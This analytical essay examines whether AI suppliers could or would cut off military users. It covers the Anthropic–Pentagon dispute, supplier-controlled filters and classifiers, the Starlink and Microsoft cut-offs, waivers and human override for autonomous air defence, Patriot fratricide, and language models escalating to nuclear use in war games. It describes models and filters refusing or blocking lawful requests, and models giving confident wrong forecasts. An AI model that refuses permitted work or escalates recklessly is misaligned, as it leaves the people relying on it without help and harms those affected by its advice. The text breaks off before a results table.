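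None of this is unique to one supplier, and Anthropic pointed out that an "all lawful uses" clause would not stop a supplier that meant to sabotage its product. Judge Katsas raised a broader worry at the appeals court's hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes him as saying, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable." That concern is a good reason to test every model, including the ones that replaced Claude.

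### Where the model runs

Ramasamy's assurances depend on the isolated networks, and wouldn't hold for a model that soldiers reached over the internet.

| Where the model runs | Can the supplier switch it off or change it mid-operation? | What the supplier can do more slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated government network | No, on the undisputed evidence about Claude | Stop sending new versions, or end the licence |
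| The supplier's own cloud | Yes, both | The same, but it has quicker means |
| The user's computers, with the weights in the user's hands | No | Stop releasing new versions |

**A supplier that runs the model on its own cloud** has almost complete control over it. Every request goes to the supplier's computers, where staff can close an account, add a filter or replace the model with another version under the same name. The user may not notice a replacement until the answers change.

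Anthropic has cut off customers before. Amodei's February statement said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. In June, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for customers worldwide after the US government restricted foreigners' access to them. Officials worried that users could trick the models into exposing flaws in software, according to IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026). It is unclear whether the shutdown affected any military users. It shows how abruptly a cloud service can disappear, though it began with an order from the US government, which had itself feared a cut-off by the supplier.

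A user who holds a model's weights has the most protection. Anyone can download an open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, keep spare copies and run it with no connection to the company. The user can also retrain it, as EdgeRunner did to make it refuse less. The original developer could still have hidden something in the weights, but the user can inspect them freely. But the best open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

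On an isolated network, the Pentagon can keep running Claude without Anthropic's help, but that doesn't give it the right to copy or retrain the model. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, argued that the department needs contractors to grant it intellectual property rights so that it can modify AI systems "with or without their participation". Without those rights, the military might have a model that the supplier can't switch off but that only the supplier can improve. If the two fell out, the model would become steadily more outdated, which would matter in a long war but hardly at all in a few hours of fighting.

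### The question an executive asked

A supplier that could interfere might not want to. The government's main evidence that Anthropic might want to interfere was a question one of the company's executives asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. People have given conflicting accounts of what the executive meant.

The official who spoke to Axios had said the question came after the Maduro raid, while Anthropic described its talks with partners as routine. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the question came "during a time of active military operations", and added in his declaration of 17 March that the executive had questioned the "propriety" of the use.

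In July, Judge Lin asked whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the job was wrong or illegal, or had some other concern, because she could not tell from the documents. According to Parloff, Harlow replied that the exact question wasn't suitable for the public record because it concerned ongoing operations, but insisted that it was about whether it was right to use Claude there. Harlow also said that the contractor had become concerned. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that even if this was correct, one executive had asked another company a question and nobody had tried to interfere.

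Judge Katsas treated the episode as a dispute over the contract's terms and wrote that it had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". His account is hard to reconcile with Michael's own view that the contract clearly allowed the use, or with Amodei's assurance before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

The timing is also puzzling. The raid lasted only hours, so if the executive asked about it afterwards, as Axios's official said, the operation was no longer under way. Michael and Harlow may have used "active" and "ongoing" loosely to describe the wider campaign around Venezuela, or they may have meant a different operation.

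Even Michael identified no step by Anthropic to stop the use, so there is no conflict on the most important point. A company that can't see how customers use its product has to ask whether they are keeping to the contract, so a question is weak evidence that it plans to interfere. The question is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about particular operations. Harlow argued that people who care may build a "corporate moral judgment" into a later version. That argument has some basis, since Anthropic trains all its models to follow principles it has chosen. But Anthropic publishes those principles, and it had been telling the Pentagon about its two limits for months.

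Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and done the damage in secret. This is a convincing case against a long-planned plot, but it does less to rule out a company that starts out honest, loses the dispute and becomes bitter. After 27 February, although the government had publicly branded Anthropic a danger to the country, Central Command went on using Claude through 38 days of air strikes in Iran. Resentment was most likely to make the company interfere then, and there is no public sign that it tried. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it might be, because Anthropic could not shut Claude off on those networks. But it could have refused to help its partners keep the service running, and Amodei promised that it would help.

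### Starlink in Ukraine

Two older cases show that suppliers sometimes limit what soldiers can do. The more alarming one involves Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which Ukrainian troops relied on for communications after Russia's 2022 invasion.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including the Kherson region, where Ukrainian forces were advancing. It cited three people familiar with the order, who said staff disabled at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian military sources told Reuters that troops lost communications, drones watching Russian forces went dark, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. One official said an attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine took the town later. The people familiar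 with the order believed Musk feared Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, and Musk had said earlier in 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine.

If Reuters was right, this is almost exactly what Michael described in his memorandum. The owner of a private company disagreed with a military operation and switched off a service in the middle of it, so soldiers lost tools they were using. It would also show that a supplier can do this even to a side it broadly supports.

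In another incident that month, which is easy to confuse with the one at Kherson, Musk refused an urgent request to turn on Starlink near Crimea, where it had not been working. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had told engineers to turn off coverage there as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet, but Isaacson later corrected this. Troops did not lose a service they already had, so this wasn't a cut-off. It is closer to the phone call that Michael said Anthropic wanted, and it shows that a company may refuse such a request.

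The comparison with Claude fails on classified networks because of how the model is hosted. Every message sent through Starlink passes through SpaceX's satellites, and the company can tell where a terminal is and disable it from California. Nothing that analysts type into Claude on a classified network passes through Anthropic. A satellite service has to run through its supplier's satellites, but an AI model is a file that the military can install on its own computers. Starlink is a very good comparison, however, for a model that runs in its supplier's cloud.

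SpaceX now owns the maker of Grok and is among the Pentagon's new AI suppliers for classified networks. The Pentagon evidently considers SpaceX reliable because the company accepted "all lawful uses". But Musk reportedly ordered the Starlink outage at Kherson, and nobody has suggested that a usage restriction caused it. A supplier with no limits in its contract can still cut off a service it controls, so soldiers' access to Grok depends more on how the Pentagon installs it than on that clause.

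### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military was closer in substance to Anthropic's. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the reviewers had looked at the company's own business records and had not read the customer's data.

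In this case, a large American company held an allied military to a limit on surveillance during a war, which shows that suppliers may act on such clauses. A company can also learn of a violation without being able to see what its customer is doing, because journalists may uncover and report it.

Still, this cut-off was very different from a model failing halfway through a strike. The unit had time to find a fallback, which troops in Michael's scenario don't have. Seven weeks passed between the article and Smith's announcement. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also ended only some services and kept working with the Israeli military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

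Microsoft could act because the data and services were on its own computers. Its customer was also foreign, and Israel's government can't invoke the Defense Production Act against an American company. The US government can threaten an American supplier with that law, lawsuits and the loss of all its federal business. Those threats would make most companies hesitate before cutting off US troops in combat, but they would be less effective against an owner who, like Musk in Reuters' account, believed he was preventing a nuclear war.

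## Exceptions, waivers and human override

Suppose an urgent operation depends on Claude, a limit covers what the troops need, and the limit takes effect immediately. The troops still keep the tool if somebody can set the limit aside in time. The fourth premise is that nobody can. Contracts and military rules offer several ways to do it. Some are settled months before the emergency. Others are decided only after it has begun, and these work only if the person who decides is already present.

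### A base under drone attack

In a hypothetical attack, 30 drones fly towards a base at 50 metres a second. Radar detects them 6 km away, two minutes before they arrive. An interceptor needs up to 20 seconds to reach a drone, which leaves 100 seconds for launching. If an officer takes eight seconds to check and approve each shot, the base can fire at 12 drones, and the other 18 get through. The operators therefore want an AI model to match interceptors to drones, including any that turn up later, and to fire without approval for each shot. The numbers are illustrative, and purpose-built software would be a more natural choice for this job than a language model.

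The operators may not need an exception. Directive 3000.09 treats "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific target group. An officer could select the whole swarm as one group, which might take 15 seconds, and let the system rank the drones and time the shots. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous under the Department of Defense definition, so a limit that followed the same wording wouldn't apply. The limit would apply once the model itself had to classify a late arrival as another attacker, a friendly drone or a light aircraft.

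Assume that the operators need the model to do that too, and that the supplier objects to fully autonomous weapons. There are at least five ways to keep some limit without leaving the base defenceless:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Delay during the attack | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carve-out written in advance | Both sides' negotiators, months earlier | None, if the wording is clear | The clause and the military's own logs |
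| Waiver on request | The supplier | Minutes at best, perhaps days | The request and the reply |
| Commander proceeds and reports afterwards | The commander | Seconds | The commander's report |
| Looser model for approved users | The supplier, when it trains the model and approves users | None for crews that have access | The list of users and any usage logs |
| "All lawful uses", with safeguards the supplier controls | The military under the contract, but the supplier's software can block a request | None, unless the software blocks something | Logs of blocked requests |

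An exception lets the model start assigning interceptors at once. Anthropic says its drafts allowed this for missile defence and similar uses. But an exception fails when an attack falls outside its wording. If a truck full of gunmen arrives with the drones, a clause about incoming aircraft and missiles doesn't cover the truck. Vaguer wording would cover more, but an officer would have to interpret it under fire, and an exception for "any defensive operation" could remove almost all of the limit. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* described a harder problem, in which a model can destroy a drone swarm almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. Negotiators could partly address this beforehand, for example by excluding airliners' usual routes from the exception.

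A waiver on request wouldn't save this base, because the drones would arrive before even a two-minute call had ended. But many emergencies come with some warning. If intelligence officers learned the evening before that an attack was likely, the base could ask for a week-long waiver and might have it by morning. This process gives both sides a good written record, but it requires telling the supplier about an operation that may be secret. The contract could instead name a Pentagon official who may grant waivers and must tell the supplier later. That would solve the secrecy problem, but the official still couldn't grant a waiver within 100 seconds.

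**A commander with standing power to proceed** could switch the system to automatic in seconds and explain why within, say, three days. This is the most flexible of the five arrangements because nobody has to foresee the emergency. It is also the easiest to abuse, because the commander writes the report and has an interest in how it reads, and the supplier may have no way to check it. Axios's sources disagreed about whether Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's work to know that users were keeping to its terms. In court, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked direct visibility into that work. If commanders declared an emergency every week, the limit would restrict very little. The supplier could have a right to withdraw after repeated misuse, with enough notice for the military to install a replacement.

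A commander can order a contract term set aside, but the order doesn't change how the model was trained. A less restrictive model helps with this problem, and Claude Gov should be less likely than the public version to refuse questions about how to shoot something down. But Anthropic's two limits applied to Claude Gov as well, so a crew using it would still need an exception. Providing a separate model also doesn't help people who have the wrong version, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or who have just joined the base and don't have an account.

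Under the last arrangement, the crew doesn't need the supplier's permission for any lawful use, but each request must still pass the supplier's filter. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks one request in 1,000 and the model sends a separate request for each of the 30 drones. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter blocks at least one request is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. They probably aren't independent, because the 30 requests would look almost the same. In the extreme case, the filter would either pass all 30 or block all 30, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking them and leaving the base with no automatic defence. Getting the supplier to change the filter would take at least as long as getting a waiver.

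### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI chose the last arrangement. It reached a deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses. The Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. The same contract also contains limits:

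- **Weapons.** The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" if the law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy says that a person must be in control.
- **Other serious decisions.** The models may not take over decisions that need a human's approval under those same rules.
- **Surveillance.** Wording added by 2 March forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys.
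- **Users.** The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI's weapons limit is weaker than Anthropic's because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Existing policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot by a supervised system defending a base against drones, so the clause arguably allows what the operators in the example want. OpenAI described its position more strictly. It listed "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line, and answered "No" when asked whether the deal would let the Pentagon use its models to power autonomous weapons.

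OpenAI also said the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its policies. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its 2023 date, but the sentence about directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The rest of the contract may settle the point. The surveillance wording begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as forbidding only surveillance that is already illegal. The published clauses include no exception for emergencies.

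OpenAI relies mainly on technology to enforce all this. It provides the models only through the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around the models. It runs classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and can update them. It won't supply models without safety training, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are "in the loop". OpenAI doesn't explain that phrase, but it probably means that the staff work alongside users and watch for problems, since having them approve each request would make the system useless in a two-minute attack. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it.

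None of the published clauses lets OpenAI approve or forbid an operation. But for the crew at the base, a filter that blocks the request has the same effect as a veto, regardless of the contract's terms on lawful uses. The deal seems inconsistent with Michael's fear of a refusal in the next fight, because the Pentagon expelled a supplier that had no technical means of enforcing its limits and signed with one that had kept the power to block requests. OpenAI said its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

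A reasonable explanation for the Pentagon's choice is that it objected above all to a company claiming authority over lawful operations, and "all lawful purposes" concedes that authority to the government. Semafor thought the Pentagon had no problem with safeguards built into a model, partly because the policies were so new. Michael's later praise for ChatGPT in Maven also suggests that the safeguards seldom interfere with ordinary work. But OpenAI's terms address the objection about authority much better than the worry about troops losing a tool.

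In June the White House addressed that worry more directly, telling national security agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that runs and updates its own safety stack at its discretion seems to have that ability. The arrangement can still comply if the Pentagon approves each change to the filters, or if officials regard the February contract as the government's approval. Otherwise OpenAI would have had to give up some of its control. OpenAI was among the eight companies the Pentagon announced on 1 May, so its terms may have changed anyway.

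### Google, xAI and the others

Less is public about the other suppliers' terms. In February, Axios reported that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems, and that the companies had lifted their usual safeguards for that use. Semafor reported that OpenAI had been comfortable with "all lawful uses" on those systems because its models had so many safeguards built in. Both reports could be right if OpenAI removed some filters but did not change the models' training.

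One of Axios's sources thought the clause hardly mattered on those systems, because people would mostly use the models to make slides. The clause matters much more on classified networks. A senior official told Axios that one company had already accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, and another source said it was xAI. The official expected Google and OpenAI to follow. Sources who knew those negotiations said that was less certain, and Google declined to comment.

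The companies also differed in how close to weapons they would go. According to Axios, xAI was the only leading lab to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's role in a bid was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and it stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. This was a business decision rather than a usage restriction, but a commander who wanted an OpenAI model to choose drones' targets would still have had to do without one.

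Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the rest of the eight presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use" in the May agreements, since Hegseth's January order requires it. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab. But the phrase doesn't specify who controls the filters. Under the same wording, one supplier could give the military a model it can adjust while another keeps a filter that only its own staff can change. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other vendors "would never hold any veto power". Whether they hold it in practice depends on the filters as well as the contract.

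### How the Pentagon handles its own emergencies

The Pentagon's own restrictions on autonomous weapons use some of the same devices. One is a carve-out that exempts supervised local defence from senior review, so the base in the example would not need that review as long as its system shoots only at drones.

For weapons outside the exemptions, the approval takes place in two stages. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Michael holds the research and engineering post, so he is one of the people whose permission a new autonomous weapon needs. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition takes his place. The reviewers check, among other things, that:

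- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force
- the design accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets
- before fielding, tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the approval no longer covers it. Replacing its AI model could easily be such a change.

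The directive also lets any of the four officials involved ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and a March 2026 summary by the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the same power. A waiver removes the two rounds of senior approval, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review remain. The directive doesn't specify how quickly the deputy secretary must answer or how long a waiver lasts. A waiver could help a force that needs a new weapon within a month, but it would be too slow for a crew that needs one within minutes.

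Commanders in the field have no general power to proceed and report later. The directive requires them to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. If the system at the base can also recognise people, the commander may not use it against the drones' launch crew just because the attack is going badly. The Pentagon evidently decided that, for this kind of weapon, a hasty decision was more dangerous than a missing capability. Anthropic made a similar judgement about its model, though unlike the Pentagon's leaders, it isn't accountable to voters.

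So little of the system's record is public that it is hard to judge how well it works. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. According to the outlet, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or that the Pentagon had waived it for those that did. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular system. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a review takes or whether anyone has ever used the waiver.

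In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The Pentagon must explain its reasons, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It can therefore grant a waiver before reporting it, and the process takes place several levels above the commander at the base.

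The White House's June memorandum also allows waivers. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "operational imperatives". They must personally report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. So the administration foresaw that enforcing the rule immediately might take away a tool that somebody needed.

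Hegseth has also tried to reduce delays that no AI company caused. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his 28 September memorandum on defending American bases and infrastructure against drones tells officials to treat a delay in approving counter-drone requests as an operational risk. Causes of delay include lengthy safety reviews and the need for permission to use radio frequencies. He also ordered a single process for approving tested systems to run on military networks, which should take days or weeks instead of months. If the base in the example lacks a working defence, these approval delays are at least as likely to be the cause as a clause in a supplier's contract.

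The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 could loosen or tighten the rules. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the president ordered the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. A language model that assigned interceptors to several batteries would then fall under weapons rules even though it fires nothing itself. This would close the gap in the rules around AI agents, but it would also require more reviews and probably lead to more requests for urgent waivers.

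### Stopping a weapon and overriding a refusal

"Human override" can mean either the power to stop a machine that is doing something wrong or the power to go ahead when a machine refuses to help. The operators of the base might need both powers within the same minute, the first if the system aims at a friendly helicopter and the second if it will not fire at a drone.

Directive 3000.09 focuses on stopping a weapon. It requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, that show the state of the system, and that include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Engineers know how to build a control that stops a weapon, because stopping it usually means withholding something it needs, such as power or permission to fire.

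Going ahead is harder because the operator has to get the machine to act, and the method depends on what is blocking it. A commander can set aside a contract term and accept the legal consequences. An administrator can turn off a filter only if the military controls it, and under OpenAI's published terms, OpenAI controls it. The operator can't switch off a refusal trained into the model, but can reword the request or try another model. If neither works in time, the operator has to assign the interceptors by hand, which in the example means 12 drones instead of 30. The base can therefore be badly damaged even if the manual fallback works as intended.

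An operator with the power to stop a weapon may also lack the time to judge every shot. Suppose the system launches an interceptor every three seconds and the operator still needs eight seconds to judge a target. The operator can then judge at most three shots in eight. If one of the 30 targets is a friendly aircraft and the operator checks targets at random, the chance of checking that aircraft is 37.5%. If the operator recognises the mistake half the time, the chance of preventing it falls to about 19%. Checking doubtful targets first would help, provided the display marks them. Critics at a Washington hearing in September similarly warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

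More time wouldn't always be enough, because the operator may have only the machine's information to go on. If the radar has labelled a light aircraft as a drone, the screen shows a drone. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a similar error with no AI involved. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

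Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, where judging intent matters and the surroundings are chaotic. His story supports this less clearly than he suggests, because an experienced leader with good information made the mistake. He accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between his sources. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or structured airspace, which makes the drone attack one of the easier cases for automation. Even there, crews supervising air-defence weapons have failed to prevent attacks on friendly aircraft.

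This matters for proposals to guarantee human control by law or design. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to this year's defence bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* called for hardcoding human control into weapons. The effect would depend heavily on the type of control. Requiring approval of every shot would let 18 drones through, while a stop button would not slow the weapon but might catch only a few mistakes.

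It may be better for people to make the important decisions before the drones arrive. The base commander could set the area, heights and speeds within which the system may fire, block off the routes that friendly aircraft use, and allow automatic fire only for the next half hour. The operator would then only have to watch whether the situation still matches those assumptions, which is much easier than judging 30 targets. An exception could require settings of this kind, so that the supplier kept a real limit and the crew never had to ask about individual shots.

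### "By exception"

An official told Albergotti that tactical operations can't be led "by exception," and administration officials told Axios it was unworkable to litigate individual uses with Anthropic before or after the fact. The position described to Axios would rule out requiring commanders to ask the supplier's permission beforehand or report to it afterward.

The objection is strong when applied to tactics. Negotiators can write exceptions only for emergencies they imagine, so an enemy will look for one they missed. Because Anthropic's two limits are public, an enemy could plan around them, for instance by mixing crewed boats into a drone attack so that the defence no longer looks like missile defence. A long list of exceptions can also burden an officer who has to remember which clause applies during an attack.

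The usual reply is that a crew doesn't need to call for permission if the exception was written in advance. The rules of engagement are also general rules with exceptions written beforehand, and crews already act under them. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons works the same way, so officials can't object to exceptions as such. They can object to a private company helping to write them, but that objection is about authority and would remain even if the exceptions never delayed anyone.

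The reply is weaker for emergencies that nobody foresaw, though a commander's power to proceed could cover many of them. Suppose carve-outs cover 90% of the urgent uses that a limit would otherwise block, and commanders use their own power in 80% of the remaining cases, hesitating or misreading the rules in the others. Soldiers would then go without the tool in 2% of those urgent cases, compared with all of them under a ban with no carve-outs or override. Reporting afterwards doesn't slow the operation, although a commander who expects a hostile review may hesitate, and the 80% figure allows for some of that. An independent military lawyer could read the report first and tell the supplier only what it needs to know.

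Neither an exception nor a waiver helps if the model refuses because of its training or a filter blocks the request. A contract that makes an exception for base defence should also require the supplier to show, in a realistic exercise on the installed system, that the model will carry out the task.

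## Whether the blocked use would have worked

The fifth premise is that the blocked use would have done more good than harm. This may not be true even if the model does what it is asked to do. Suppose the base under drone attack had been granted an exception to the limit and the model fired as asked, but one interceptor hit a transport aircraft full of soldiers. The troops might have been better off if the limit had stayed in place.

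### The break-even point

The formula given earlier assumed that a blocked use would either have worked or have done harm. Real tools can do neither, or both, so it helps to have two separate chances. Let p be the chance that the tool gives the benefit B, and let q now mean the chance that it causes the harm H, such as firing on friendly forces. Compared with doing nothing, the limit is a net loss when

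pB > qH

In an example with invented numbers, drones attack an outpost and will kill 10 people if nobody stops them. An AI system that fires without human approval has a 60% chance of saving them, so the expected benefit, pB, is 6 lives. The system also has a probability q of shooting down a transport aircraft with 40 people on board. If q is 5%, the expected harm is 2 lives, and a limit that blocks the system leads to 4 more deaths on average. If q is 30%, the expected harm is 12 lives, and the limit saves 6 lives on average. The expected harm equals the expected benefit when q is 15%.

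Doing nothing is seldom the real alternative, though. If a crew firing by hand has a chance p₀ of getting the benefit and q₀ of causing the harm, the limit is a net loss only when

(p − p₀)B > (q − q₀)H

The table keeps the system's 60% chance of success and the 40 people on the aircraft, and changes what happens without the system.

| Without the AI system | People at risk in the outpost | The limit is a net loss if q is below |
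| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody fires | 10 | 15% |
| A crew firing by hand saves them 40% of the time and hits the aircraft 1% of the time | 10 | 6% |
| The enemy overruns the outpost and kills everyone | 200 | any value |

In the last row the system saves 120 lives on average and can't kill more than 40. By this arithmetic a commander facing certain defeat should switch it on even if it were sure to hit the aircraft. (The law of war may still forbid an attack that the arithmetic favours.)

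Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different rows. Michael's example of a missile heading for the United States belongs in the last row, where almost any tool is worth trying. A supplier worried about unreliable weapons is more likely to be thinking of the second row, where trained people could do most of the job and a machine would do it somewhat faster.

### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone in the coalition.

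Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In the first case it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Defense Science Board found that the coalition's electronic system for telling friends from enemies performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

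Commanders then added a human check, but that also failed, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Units left the automatic mode on but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers "to ready", meaning only to prepare them. He didn't know, or forgot under pressure, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. The interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, searched for it with its own sensor, and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

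Patriot's error rate looks tiny when measured per friendly flight and alarming when measured per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. But two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of engagements. A weapon that correctly recognised 99.9% of friendly aircraft would still fire at about 41 of them if it judged each of those 41,000 flights once.

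Even so, Patriot's automation probably did more good than harm in that war. Hawley wrote that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and fast for people to control each step. Without automation, the crews might have stopped only a few of the nine missiles, and one hit on a crowded camp could have killed many more than three people. But the Army could have kept most of that benefit while making fewer mistakes. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators, and both would lower q without switching the weapon off.

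After the second incident, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, went further and required specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get that permission, so in Hawley's view the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles. This limit, which the US military imposed on itself, left troops without an automated defence they might have needed within minutes.

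Hawley put much of the blame on how the Army used the system. The automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles high above the atmosphere, where commanders would accept a lot of risk to stop a warhead. The Army reused it in crowded lower airspace without thinking hard enough about the difference. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also reduced crews' training and experience, and taught them to trust the software. A general later asked how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

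Hawley thinks highly automated defences are clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and that a crew that distrusts the machine too much could be overwhelmed. But he objects to calling a system supervised just because a person is sitting in front of it. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Current defences make this mistake too, so q₀ isn't zero. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, as New Lines Magazine recounted. Both crew members ejected safely.

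### Language models in simulated wars

Patriot's software does one job. Language models are general tools, and researchers have mostly tested them as advisers or national leaders in imaginary conflicts.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline.

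GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or further in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Claude reached that level in 86% of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. None of the models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly.

There were few games, and only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2's escalation also may not have been a mistake, since it lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline. Whether the escalation "worked" depends on whether a victory that includes nuclear strikes counts as a benefit, which the game's scoring can't settle.

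The clearer failures were confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong. One turn before the end of a 12-turn game, Claude had a large lead in territory and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. An officer reading such a forecast would have had little warning that it was wrong. Nobody has published how often the models on the Pentagon's classified networks make confident errors, although q depends heavily on that rate.

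Models can also change their advice when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 prompts, made by varying the countries and wording in 151 scenarios, and ran each prompt five times per model. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43% of these prompts. Some of this variation is expected, because the study shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness. But staff who have time to ask only once can't tell whether they have received the model's usual answer or an unusual one.

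Most of the scenarios have no right answer, which makes it hard to turn these results into a value for q. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer. They gave nine models 136 tactical problems based on real conflicts since 1945, and military lawyers wrote checklists for grading whether each recommendation obeyed the law of war. These are the results for some of the models:

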